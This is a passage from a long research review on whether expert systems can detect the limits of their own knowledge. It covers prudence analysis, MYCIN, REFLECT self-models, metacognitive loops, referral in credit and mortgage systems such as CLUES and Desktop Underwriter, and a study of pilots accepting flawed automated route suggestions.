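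Dazeley and Byeong Ho Kang, who had also worked on the 1996 experiment, looked at the rules instead of the values. Their method, Rated MCRDR (RM), uses a form of ripple-down rules in which several rules can each give a conclusion for one case. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights, receives a 1 for each final rule that fired and a 0 for each that did not. It learns which conclusions usually go with which combinations of rules. When the network's conclusion differs from the rules' conclusion, the system issues a warning.

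Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley (2012), in *RM and RDM, a Preliminary Evaluation of Two Prudent RDR Techniques*, compared the two methods on three small public data sets. On one of these, they ran RM on the same 250 cases with two settings of a number that controls how fast the network adjusts to new rules. The results show the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. With the number at 0.01, the system missed only 7 of 153 errors but put false warnings on 89 of the 97 correct answers. At 0.9, it raised only 50 false alarms but missed 34 errors.

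The same three researchers then tried both methods on 2,000 poker hands and on 1,755 records from a real internet bank, testing the bank's numerical and categorical data separately. *Prudent Fraud Detection in Internet Banking* (Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley, 2012) gives the counts used to calculate the percentages below. The RM figures are for a setting of 0.01.

| Data | Method | Missed errors | False alarms | Answers that were wrong | Warnings that were justified |
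|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, categorical | RM | 422 | 185 | 86% | 85% |
| Bank, categorical | RDM | 25 | 54 | 86% | 96% |
| Bank, numerical | RM | 179 | 869 | 31% | 30% |
| Bank, numerical | RDM | 497 | 61 | 33% | 55% |
| Poker | RM | 273 | 559 | 51% | 57% |
| Poker | RDM | 951 | 43 | 51% | 63% |

Maruatona and colleagues considered both methods practical for detecting bank fraud, but the last two columns do not support this for RM. On the bank data, answers with a warning were no more likely to be wrong than other answers, so checking cases at random would have worked as well. RDM missed only 25 of 1,506 errors on the categorical data, but most answers there were wrong, and warning on every case would have missed none and raised 249 false alarms. In the thyroid experiment the system was right 97 per cent of the time, which makes the errors much harder to pick out.

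RDM missed 87 per cent of the errors on the numerical bank data and 93 per cent in poker. A poker hand, like a position in tic-tac-toe, depends on how its parts go together, so the problem is probably again one of ordinary values in unusual combinations. The researchers had also set RDM to warn only if more than two fifths of a case's attributes looked out of place. This reduces false alarms, but a system with such a threshold would not flag the electric car even if the garage had recorded its engine type, because that is only one attribute.

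These tests again used simulated experts, which were right only 60 to 73 per cent of the time on the bank data. Dazeley, Park and Kang (2011), in *Online knowledge validation with prudence analysis in a document management application*, used human expertise to test RM on a system that classifies health documents. They also examined what happens when the developer relies entirely on warnings to decide what to correct, as in the harder version of the thyroid experiment. They found the system surprisingly robust, even when they let the warnings become quite inaccurate.

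One method examines the values in a case and the other the pattern of rules that fired, so each may catch errors that the other misses. Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues combined the two in *Evaluating accuracy in prudence analysis for cyber security* (2017) and called the result Integrated Prudence Analysis. In *Rapid anomaly detection using integrated prudence analysis (IPA)* (2018), they reported a net improvement in accuracy over the separate methods on public data sets.

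## Can a system judge its competence from a model of itself?

If the garage also recorded the colour of every car, a prudent program would warn about the first yellow car just as it would about the first electric one. It can detect that a value is new to a rule, but it cannot determine whether the value matters without information about why the rule works.

MYCIN contained very little knowledge of this kind, as William Clancey discovered when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His teaching program, GUIDON, could show students a rule but could not justify it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey therefore examined the rules to find out what their writers had known but left out.

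### The reasons behind a rule

MYCIN has a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients younger than eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule contains only the patient's age and the advice against the drug, not the reason connecting them.

Clancey wrote in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that experts can depart from a rule in a difficult case because they can reason about its justification. For example, a physician who knows why a rule advises against giving tetracycline to children can tell when to break it. The drug can blacken a child's teeth but will not kill the child, so this harm may be acceptable when the infection might.

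Clancey called such reasons support knowledge, and found that the rules also left out structure and strategy. Structural knowledge relates the concepts in the rules to one another. MYCIN's knowledge base did not even explicitly state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategic knowledge explains why the program works in a particular order, such as why it establishes that a patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. The rule writers had expressed such decisions only through the order of a rule's conditions.

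These omissions can hide a limit of the system's competence. One rule gives weak evidence for two organisms if a patient with bacterial meningitis is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is a screening clause, based on the assumption that younger patients are not alcoholics. The rule therefore does not apply to a 16-year-old alcoholic, and nothing in it shows that the age condition reflects a social assumption rather than a medical fact.

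The missing reasons were hard to recover. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or answered slowly and tentatively, because they no longer think about intermediate steps that are the same for nearly every patient. Reorganising MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of discussion with the people who had written them.

For Rule 1 of the car system, the causal chain might be: bright headlamps mean a charged battery, the same battery feeds the starter motor, turning the key sends current to the motor, so silence means the motor has failed. A program that stored the second step could check whether it holds, and would no longer treat the electric car as an ordinary case. The program would catch the automatic with its lever in Drive only if its author had described the wiring in enough detail to include the safety switch. Clancey pointed out that a causal explanation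 can always go into more detail, so its author has to stop somewhere.

He also described an outbreak that MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed. Meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley, appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not travelled to the valley, because freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A specialist could make sense of this because the fungus had still reached the patients, only by a different route. A program with a model of how infections reach people might have done so too, if the model treated travel as just one possible route.

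Clancey wrote a small program with a model of this sort. It restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program used this account only to explain rules. Clancey thought causal knowledge was often better for checking that a finished diagnosis fits than for finding one, because physicians cannot directly confirm most of the steps.

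### REFLECT and the office plan

Around 1990 a European research project, REFLECT, tried to give systems knowledge of their own reasoning by adding a second system on top of the first. Bredeweg (1992), in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour*, described the problem from the point of view of the University of Amsterdam, one of the partners. The people who build a system usually understand why it solves some problems and fails on others, and REFLECT aimed to put that understanding, which the system itself lacks, into the second system.

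The second system reasons about a self-model, an explicit description of the first system's knowledge and methods that leaves out programming details. The REFLECT project wrote its self-models in KADS, a method for designing knowledge-based systems. KADS separates domain knowledge (facts about the subject), inference knowledge (the steps that use those facts) and task knowledge (the order of the steps), according to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Reinders, Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (1991) argued that a self-model should also be selective. That keeps it manageable, but the second system cannot reason about anything the model omits.

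Karbach and Voß describe the project's main example, OFFICE-PLAN, in *MODEL-K for prototyping and strategic reasoning at the knowledge level*. The program assigns employees to rooms. Its domain knowledge covers the employees, the rooms and requirements such as keeping smokers apart from non-smokers. Its inference steps include turning the requirements into constraints on particular people, finding assignments that satisfy them, and filtering out assignments that provide too little space or too few computers. The task knowledge puts these steps in order.

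Voß, Karbach and colleagues (1990) wanted a system to assess a problem before starting to solve it, and they built ten small "competence specialists" for OFFICE-PLAN. They wrote that problems like OFFICE-PLAN's usually have more requirements than any arrangement can satisfy, so solving them well means finding the right compromise.

| Specialist | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| FEASI | Compares the resources that people need with those available | Before solving |
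| CONTRA-R, CONTRA-C | Find and remove contradictory requirements or constraints | Before solving |
| RED-R, RED-C, RED-CF, SIMPLE-D | Remove redundancies and narrow the choice of rooms | Before solving |
| COMIC | Splits up a problem that is too complex and reuses partial solutions | During solving |
| TACKLE-TIME | Divides limited time between proposing and testing arrangements | During solving |
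| CASY | Uses a library of complete cases | As a shortcut past the solving process |

Suppose that one constraint puts Monika and Uli in the same room and another puts them in different rooms. OFFICE-PLAN cannot recognise the contradiction because it treats "same" and "different" only as names. CONTRA-C, which has a list of opposites, reads the constraints from the self-model, finds the contradictory pair and records that the problem contains inconsistent knowledge. It then prompts the user to choose which constraint to give up, and removes that one before OFFICE-PLAN starts looking for rooms.

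A list of opposites reveals only contradictions between two constraints. If Monika must share an office with Uli, and Uli with Hans, but Monika must not share with Hans, the three constraints cannot all be met, even though no two of them are opposites. OFFICE-PLAN would have to search for an arrangement and fail before anyone learned that there was none.

The usual remedy for an unsolvable problem was relaxation, which means solving a similar but easier problem. Voß and colleagues listed three ways to do this: drop a requirement, weaken its condition, or change the world. In an office, that might mean ignoring a preference, accepting a nearby room instead of the one next door, or buying another computer. Because relaxation answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, it matters that CONTRA-C left the choice to the user. This is a limited form of referral, in which a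 person makes the compromise and the program does the remaining work.

The specialists determine whether the problem as stated has a solution and how to reach one in the available time, but they can't detect whether the statement is complete. If an employee uses a wheelchair and nobody has recorded which rooms have steps outside, an arrangement that doesn't work may pass all ten specialists' checks. Karbach and Voß also report no test of how often the specialists missed an unsolvable problem or flagged a solvable one.

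### Missing values and missing models

Bredeweg gave a fuller list of questions for assessing competence. Before solving, the second system should check whether the first can understand the problem and whether it can solve it. During solving, it should compare what is happening with what was expected. Afterwards, it should check whether the answer is correct, whether there is a better one, which parts are less reliable and whether anything is missing. Bredeweg left these last questions for others to study, although the driver of the electric car needs a check on the finished answer.

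The second system would decide whether a problem is solvable by looking for contradictory, missing or irrelevant knowledge. Bredeweg tried out these ideas on GARP, a program that predicts how a physical system will behave, using words such as "rising" and "steady". Some missing knowledge is easy for GARP to detect. If three quantities each have opposing influences, and nobody has specified which influence is stronger, each quantity may rise, fall or stay steady. The program then predicts 27 states, and the growing number of predictions is a sign that information is missing.

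GARP builds its predictions from a library of partial models, each of which describes one component or process. If the library has no model for a process, the predictions leave it out, and nothing in them shows the omission. Bredeweg considered it "almost impossible" for the program to spot this kind of gap. One rough check is whether every kind of component in the program's classification has a model, but this misses any kind that is also absent from the classification. Bredeweg called the work on competence an initial step and had not yet built it into a complete working system.

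### Keeping the model true

According to CORDIS, the project's experiments showed that adding a second system required little or no change to the first. In one experiment, the researchers combined several existing diagnostic systems without altering any of them. The claim is plausible, but it leaves out the work of writing the self-model. OFFICE-PLAN already contained one because its builders had written it in MODEL-K, a language for turning KADS models into working programs. For a system like MYCIN, someone would first have to recover the structure and reasons that Clancey had found missing.

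A self-model must also be kept up to date while the system runs, and CORDIS lists this among the design decisions that a builder must make. TACKLE-TIME, for example, divides the time according to how many arrangements OFFICE-PLAN has proposed and rejected, so outdated counts may lead it to the wrong decision. The MODEL-K language solved part of this problem, because a MODEL-K program is an extension of its own model and neither can change without the other. However, the specialists still used copies of some of the data, which MODEL-K by default updated only when control passed from one system to the other.

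The builder must also decide when the first system should hand control to the second. If it hands over only in a crisis, it has to recognise the crisis itself, which is the ability it lacks. If it hands over after every step, it does so more often than necessary. Karbach and Voß chose a separate scheduler that could call either system. They did not add a third system to assess the second, because they did not see where the knowledge for it would come from.

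### Competence as a judgment by others

Lecoeuche and colleagues (1996), in *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, put less trust in self-examination. They defined competence as the capability to decide and act, "established by someone else". They gave the example of the hedgehog, which rolls into a ball when frightened. This worked well until cars were invented, and hedgehogs have not learned to stop doing it from seeing others run over. People are better at recognising that their skills are out of date, mostly because other people comment on their decisions. Expert systems rarely had any way to take in such comments.

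Lecoeuche and colleagues proposed a competence assessment module that would work alongside the expert system. One part would monitor the system by observing its reasoning and using feedback from users, and the other would modify the system when necessary. They also wanted the system to have a model of the organisation around it. Investigating a car accident, for instance, may require a road engineer, a vehicle engineer and a psychologist, who can pass questions to one another only if they know their own limits and each other's fields.

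Feedback can reveal a limit that no self-model describes. A mechanic who opens the electric car and finds no starter motor can report the error, even though whoever wrote Rule 1 never thought of such cars. The report comes too late to help that driver, but it could prevent the same misdiagnosis for later ones.

The module remained a proposal. Lecoeuche and colleagues expected the part that modifies the system to be by far the harder one. They also thought rule-based systems would be difficult to assess, for the reasons Clancey had given, and that the module was "rather some way off" even for more suitable kinds of program.

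### Noting that something is amiss

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis described a method they called the metacognitive loop, which can work even if the program cannot identify what is wrong. The program notes an anomaly, which they define as a deviation from expected values or outcomes, then assesses it and puts a response in place. If it cannot find the cause, it can ask for help, proceed by trial and error, or give up and work on something else.

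One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. The vehicle would have done better if it had expected to move forward and checked whether it was moving. Another is a satellite that turned away from Earth on command and then could not receive the command to turn back. If it had expected to hear from Earth frequently, it would have recognised from the silence that something was wrong.

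These expectations are also part of a self-model, and a person has to supply most of them. But a single expectation can cover failures with many causes. A vehicle programmed to expect forward motion can detect that it is stuck whether the obstacle is a fence, deep sand or something its designers never considered. It can therefore detect failures with unknown causes, provided that they produce a known symptom.

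Anderson and Perlis applied the same idea to reasoning. In their active logic, each inference takes one step of time. If a statement and its negation are both present at one step, the program records the contradiction at the next and can begin to repair it. This would have detected the contradiction in McCarthy's example of a male patient with amniotic fluid, but only if MYCIN had also had a rule that amniotic fluid implies pregnancy.

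Anderson and Perlis reported that the loop had improved several kinds of system, including planners and programs that converse with people. *The metacognitive loop I* describes experiments with reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. These learners coped better with unexpected changes when they had the loop.

Such learners find out quickly whether their actions have worked, but a consultation program usually doesn't. When the car system reports a failed starter motor, it has reached its goal and nothing has deviated from what it expected. Jones and Goel (2011), in *Perceptually Grounded Self-Diagnosis and Self-Repair of Domain Knowledge*, dealt with this by attaching to each concept a procedure for checking it against the world. Their example is a program that plays the strategy game FreeCiv and predicts how much a new city will produce. If the prediction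 is wrong, the program checks the estimates behind it, such as population growth and food supply, to find which was wrong. This can expose an error that nobody foresaw, but only after the program has built the city.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes Minitap, a recent descendant of the metacognitive loop in which cooperating AI agents operate a mobile phone. The deciding agent receives a history of what the group has done, with instructions to change strategy after repeated failures. A separate detector looks for repeated actions on the same screen, actions that leave the screen unchanged, and short cycles between a few screens. The first time it finds one of these patterns, it sends the deciding agent a warning with the evidence. If it finds another before the phone reaches a new screen, it marks the current subgoal as failed and forces a new plan.

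Minitap's detector, like the vehicle that expects to move forward, can register that a button does nothing without identifying the cause. It would not react to a wrong action that opened a new screen, so the deciding agent has to catch that kind of mistake. Minitap scored 100 per cent on AndroidWorld, a standard set of tasks in phone apps, but the test contained no task beyond its abilities, so the score does not show whether Minitap would recognise one.

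Scientific research gives fewer immediate signs of failure than a phone screen. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents on 100 research tasks, identifies the lack of a metacognitive loop as the root cause of their failures. The agents could carry out each step but did not check whether the results were valid or change their plans when the results were invalid.

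## Which systems in use referred cases to people, and how common was it?

An expert system can refer a case to a person without examining its own knowledge. Suppose the garage adds the rule "IF the engine is a diesel, THEN send the car to the diesel mechanic". The program will then refer every diesel, but only because whoever wrote the rule had already decided that diesels were too hard for it. This is planned referral. In detected referral, the program itself detects that its knowledge is insufficient. For example, it might work through its rules, find no cause for the silent engine and dim headlamps, and pass the car to a mechanic. The difference matters most for kinds of cases that nobody considered when building the system, because only detected referral might catch them.

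Some large commercial systems used an arrangement between the two. The program settled only the cases that its rules approved and passed the rest to staff by default. This default needs no metaknowledge. It refers the flat battery to staff because no rule covers it, but does not refer the electric car because Rule 1 wrongly covers it.

### Unusual charges at American Express

American Express had a computer system that approved routine card charges, and its Authorizer's Assistant (AA) was an expert system for the charges that this computer referred. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave the purchase of a $5,000 Oriental rug as an example, and put the number of US cardholders at about 20 million. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) reports that AA went into production throughout the United States in November 1989. When AA could not resolve a charge, it sent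 the charge to a human authorizer with its advice.

A charge could therefore be referred twice, from the computer to AA and from AA to a person. The second referral seems to have been the default for charges that AA left unresolved. These may have included both charges that no rule covered and charges that its rules flagged as suspicious, and the authorizer would want to know which kind each was. Dzierzanowski and colleagues do not separate the two groups or say how many charges AA passed on. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, credited AA with doing the work of 700 authorizers, which gives an idea of how much work it took over but not how much it left for people.

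*The Credit Assistant* is mainly about a sister system of that name, which helped analysts review accounts. Statistical models, rather than the expert system's knowledge, selected the accounts for human attention by looking for possible credit risk or fraud. The Credit Assistant then pointed out each account's interesting features and recommended an action. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case, and the new system gathered the data and gave its advice in one.

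The company planned to let the Credit Assistant decide some cases alone, and gave managers a control panel for adjusting how many. If the volume of work was unexpectedly high, a manager could let the system decide more of them. The same account might then go to an analyst on a quiet day but not on a busy one, although the system had no more information about it. The line between the program's cases and the analysts' cases therefore depended partly on how busy the analysts were, and did not mark the limit of the program's competence. This may still be sensible if managers release the easiest cases first. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list "referral reduction" as one of three broad uses for such systems, alongside managing the flow of work and giving advice.

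### Loans that a program could approve but not refuse

*Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes CLUES, an expert system used by the American mortgage lender Countrywide. Using selected information from the loan application, credit report and property appraisal, CLUES either approved a loan or passed it to a human underwriter, the person who judges whether a loan is an acceptable risk. If CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide paid out the money without further review. The system had been running since February 1993 and was processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches.

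CLUES could not reject an application, so an underwriter reviewed every one that might fail. American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages* adds that the program flagged the problem items and suggested solutions. CLUES could approve a loan in as little as ten seconds, while the manual procedure sometimes took 40 minutes, so Countrywide had a good reason to keep referrals few.

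People had set the criteria in advance, and these included income, cash reserves and ability to handle debt, so most referrals were probably of applicants who failed a known test. An applicant with an unforeseen kind of income might also have reached an underwriter, simply because the rules did not add up to an approval. But if a loan had ordinary figures and the selected information left out the feature that made it unusual, CLUES would approve it and no one would look at it again.

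The figure of 8,500 covers every loan that CLUES processed, whatever the result, so it does not give a referral rate. GE Mortgage Insurance used a related system, GENIUS, to decide whether to insure mortgages. Golibersuch (1995) reports that in GENIUS's first month, underwriters agreed with 98 per cent of its recommendations to approve.

That is a low rate of disagreement, but it does not show how many of the other applications were false alarms, meaning that an underwriter would have approved them at once. The comparison also measures only agreement with underwriters, who can be wrong. If GENIUS and the underwriters both approved a new kind of borrower who then stopped paying, the loan would still count as a success.

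### "Out of Scope"

Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, has had an expert system called Desktop Underwriter (DU) in production since June 1995. DU separates bad risks from cases it cannot judge. *Desktop Underwriter*, a 1997 paper about the system, describes how it combines rules of thumb with statistics and can work with incomplete, unverified and conflicting data. DU makes one recommendation about the borrower's credit and another about whether the loan is eligible.

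DU has two results that withhold approval. "Refer with Caution" is a judgment about risk. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2015) explains that such a loan has a combination of risk factors that makes serious delinquency more likely than for an approved loan, and that Fannie Mae will not accept it as a DU loan if the data were accurate. "Out of Scope" means that DU cannot underwrite the product, mortgage or borrower. The official text, which Homebuyer.com reprints in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, then requires the lender to underwrite the loan manually. That text dates from April 2009, and Fannie Mae's index of the guide still lists it beside topics revised in 2024.

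CLUES gave the same answer whether it had found something against the borrower or could not assess the loan. DU labels loans it cannot assess "Out of Scope", so an underwriter who receives one can tell that the program has found nothing against the borrower, and can start afresh.

The official text does not explain how DU detects that a loan is out of scope. The wording suggests that DU checks whether the product, mortgage and borrower are of types it was built to handle, which would be an applicability condition for the whole system. If so, this is planned referral, because people set the limits. It is still more useful than MYCIN's entry condition, which left the physician to decide whether the patient belonged to the program's field.

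A check of this sort depends on the lender describing the loan correctly. If the lender enters a manufactured home (one built in a factory and moved to its site) as an ordinary house, DU receives an ordinary case, much as the car system did from the driver of the electric car. DU partly remedies this by using a source of facts that the lender does not control. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, DU warns the lender when Fannie Mae's own property database indicates that the home may be manufactured. It also issues a message when a lender resubmits a loan unusually often, since this may be a sign that someone is adjusting the data. However, these messages do not change DU's recommendation, and the guide cautions that the absence of a message does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data.

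Referral can also change the standard that a borrower has to meet. The *Selling Guide* allows debt payments of up to 50 per cent of monthly income for a loan that DU underwrites. For manual underwriting the limit is 36 per cent, or up to 45 per cent if the borrower has a good enough credit score and sufficient reserves. Someone who earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,880 towards debts has a ratio of 48 per cent. DU could approve this person, but if the loan is out of scope, the underwriter normally cannot. An unnecessary referral may therefore lead to a rejection as well as a delay.

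The lender makes the final decision in any case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2023), the American regulator of consumer lending, notes that lenders can make a loan after an automated system has recommended caution, and can refuse one that it has accepted. The Bureau examined about six million applications from 2019 to see which facts best predicted a refusal. It scored each statistical model from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). A model that included the automated result scored 0.71. Without the result, the score fell to 0.62, a larger drop than for leaving out the credit score, the debt ratio or the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Lenders' decisions therefore usually match the program's, although the comparison doesn't show whether lenders defer to the program or simply agree with it.

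### The first report of its kind

PEIRS, the pathology system that grew by ripple-down rules, did not refer cases to people. Pathologists checked its reports, both ordinary and strange, and had to notice the strange ones themselves. When they found a mistake, they added a rule. Edwards, Malor and colleagues (1993), in *Peirs*, present it as a system that its users maintained, because the difficulty of maintaining rules had held back earlier attempts to automate the interpretation of laboratory reports.

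Prudence, which warns about values that are new to a rule, was meant to reduce this checking. The commercial software from the same research has a simpler safeguard. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019), it shows every "first-of-a-kind" report to an expert, who can change it and must approve it before a clinician receives it. The expert may then choose to automate the release of further reports.

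This is closer to detected referral than anything in the credit systems, because nobody has to list the new kinds of report in advance. But it seems to apply to reports rather than to patients. If an unusual patient receives a comment the expert has already approved for release, nothing about the report is new. In the garage, the first report of a failed starter motor would go to a mechanic for approval. If the electric car produced the fifty-first such report, the garage might already be sending them out automatically.

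Laboratories also want to release measurements without a person looking at each one, which they call auto-validation. In *Auto-Validation with RippleDown*, a paper for the company that sells the software, Compton (2013) argues that rules written to interpret results can also do this. An expert who writes detailed comments has already described which results make sense together, so the software can hold back those that do not and release the rest. The main aim is to find laboratory errors, so a result may fail the check because someone mixed up a sample, even though the system's medical knowledge is adequate.

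### Limits set from outside

People can also set a system's limits themselves instead of relying on it to recognise them. Suppose a health authority lets a program issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The program can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

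The list restricts which drugs the system can prescribe, but not which patients can use it. Someone with a rash that only looks like acne could still receive a cream from the list. Such a mistake is less dangerous because the program cannot prescribe a drug with serious effects on the whole body, but the restriction doesn't help anyone detect the mistake.

Physicians have to detect the errors, and their review becomes lighter as the number of patients grows, even for unusual patients. If one prescription in 100 were unsuitable, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 was. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of finding none among the first 500, even if the physicians recognised every mistake. The staged review is therefore a good way to discover frequent errors but a poor way to discover the rare kind of patient the system was not built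 for. By the time such a patient arrives, a physician may be reviewing only a sample.

### Easy and hard questions of law

The clearest attempt to have a program decide which questions need a person was a research program, not a system in use. Anne Gardner wrote it at Stanford and described it in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987). It analysed contract law problems of the kind set in first-year law examinations. In one problem, a buyer and a seller exchange telegrams about a carload of salt, and the student must decide whether they have made a contract.

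The legal rules use terms such as "offer" and "acceptance", which no rule defines completely. For each term, the program had to decide whether the facts fitted it and whether that question was easy or hard.

1. It tried common-sense rules about the ordinary meaning of the term.
2. It compared the facts with stored examples based on past cases, some of which fitted the term and some of which did not.
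3. If the ordinary meaning gave an answer and no example pointed the other way, it treated the question as easy and accepted the answer.
4. If the examples pointed both ways, or contradicted the ordinary meaning, or if nothing gave an answer, it treated the question as hard.

A question could also be hard because two legal rules conflicted. The program then followed the consequences of each answer separately, producing a branching set of analyses, and left a lawyer to argue for one of them.

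The program detected that the second telegram in the salt problem was difficult because its sources disagreed, without anyone having marked the telegram as difficult in advance. This would have counted as detected referral if the program had been used in a law office. CLUES, by comparison, had no answer that meant "people could reasonably decide this either way".

A question may be hard in Gardner's sense because good lawyers disagree about it, not because the program lacks knowledge, and more knowledge might only give each side more cases. A more worrying problem is that the program could label a hard question easy because the difficult case was missing from its library. It called a question easy when it found no example against the obvious answer. This is a lack-of-knowledge inference, and a small library of examples could not make it reliable for the whole of contract law.

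### What people said, and what nobody counted

Researchers who worked on the problem agreed that expert systems could not usually recognise their limits. Compton and colleagues called this a major problem with expert systems in general, and added that even thorough testing before a system went into use showed only that it would make few errors, not what they would be or when they would occur. In *Reflection and competent problem solving* (1991), Voß, Karbach and colleagues wrote that "most of today's knowledge based systems are far from being competent" and complained that the systems did not degrade gracefully. REFLECT, the European project on self-models, started from the same view. The CORDIS record of its objectives lists several abilities that people expect of human experts and that current systems lacked, starting with competence assessment.

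These three statements come from well-informed people, but they are not counts, so "most" could mean 60 per cent of systems or 99. They are also not fully independent, since Voß and Karbach worked on REFLECT's main example and two of the three therefore come from connected researchers. All three introduce a proposed remedy, which gave the researchers some reason to present the problem as widespread. They were probably right, since Buchanan had made the same complaint in 1981, when the field was small enough to know well.

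There appears to be no survey of this. One could count the systems with an output that means "this is outside my knowledge" in papers from the conferences on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, which began in 1989 with 30 papers. The result would be hard to generalise, because companies and their suppliers often wrote these papers about their own successes. For example, two American Express employees wrote *The Credit Assistant* with someone from the firm that supplied the programming software. According to BIZRULES, a site about business rules, the president of a software vendor believes that companies keep their successful expert systems secret. If that is true, even a complete count of the published systems would leave out many of the best ones.

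The count would also depend on how referral is defined. CLUES sent loans to people every day, but it had no separate output for a loan it could not judge. DU has such an output, though people apparently decided beforehand what would trigger it. Referral was routine in at least some large credit operations if it includes any system that passed some cases to staff. If the program itself must detect a gap in its knowledge, none of the credit systems described here clearly qualifies. The share of all expert systems in use that could do this is unknown.

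Since 2018, many American mortgage lenders have had to report which automated system they used for each application and what result it gave, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These reports should show how often DU returns "Out of Scope". But under a policy in the Federal Register (2019), the Bureau leaves the automated result out of its published loan-by-loan data, so outsiders cannot count these results from those records.

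## How well do users find the limits when the system does not?

If an expert system cannot detect a gap in its own knowledge, its user has to. Designers usually relied on this, assuming that users knew the subject, would bring only suitable cases and would reject bad advice. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) described keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for brittle systems. The program makes a recommendation, and the person uses their own expertise to make the final decision.

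MYCIN's builders also relied on users to recognise its limits. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the program was robust enough to help users who took care to enter medically correct information. McCarthy did not take that care when he entered a culture from amniotic fluid for a male patient. The builders also wanted physicians to be able to question the advice, partly because legal guidelines discouraged doctors from prescribing drugs without understanding why they were appropriate. But the builders admitted that the rules MYCIN displayed in reply were often hard to understand in isolation.

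A physician who noticed during a consultation that MYCIN was following the wrong line of reasoning could do little about it. The program controlled the dialogue, so the user had to answer the remaining questions, wait for the advice and then ignore it. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed a similar situation outside medicine, where technicians were troubleshooting with an expert system that could make the same kind of error.

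The MYCIN team planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did. Outside experts rated the program's advice in isolation, so their ratings do not show whether a physician using MYCIN would have recognised its worst recommendations.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested people and program together. When a storm blocks an aircraft's route, the crew has to choose a new one, weighing safety, fuel, time and the passengers' comfort. Layton and colleagues built a program that displayed routes and weather on a map and calculated the fuel and arrival time for each route. It came in three versions:

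- **Sketching only:** the pilot draws a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program fills in the details.
- **Suggestions on request:** the pilot can also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions:** as soon as the program detects a problem with the original route, it proposes another that avoids all forecast turbulence and rain. The pilot can still use the other tools.

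Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, ten with each version. They had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each replanned the same four flights in the same order while thinking aloud. With every version, the pilot had access to the same weather data and made the final choice.

The program treated forecasts as certain. On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this led it to automatically suggest an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which might have grown together before the aircraft arrived. A western route was better. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who followed the program's suggestion or chose a similar route without seeing the suggestion.

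| Flight | Suggested route | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to the Chicago area | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Good | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The second flight shows the benefit of suggestions. Four of the pilots who could only sketch went south of the storm, where headwinds added about 3 per cent to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flight. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the map of the winds. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north.

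The suggestions did harm on the third flight. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports on the same experiment and states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test on the first two flights. The same test on the third gives a probability of about 30 per cent that differences this large would arise by chance.

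The evidence that suggestions changed the pilots' thinking is stronger for the first flight, where the corresponding probability was below 0.4 per cent. The suggested route was reasonable, so nothing went wrong. But six of the ten sketching pilots stayed farther from the storm than the program proposed, and some talked about what would happen if the storm moved.

Layton and colleagues attributed this difference to what each version led the pilots to look at. At one navigation point, a pilot drawing a route round the storm could either turn towards the destination, close to the storm, or carry on past it. To choose, he had to enlarge that part of the map, and seeing how narrow the gap was made him wonder whether the forecast was right. Of the 20 pilots who could get a finished route from the program, 18 looked at it only on the national map and concluded that it was fine.

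The researchers made a similar oversight. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised this would affect the first flight.

### How a checked plan can still be wrong

The pilots who accepted the eastern route seem to have checked it. On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with only five of the sketching pilots and three of those with suggestions on request.

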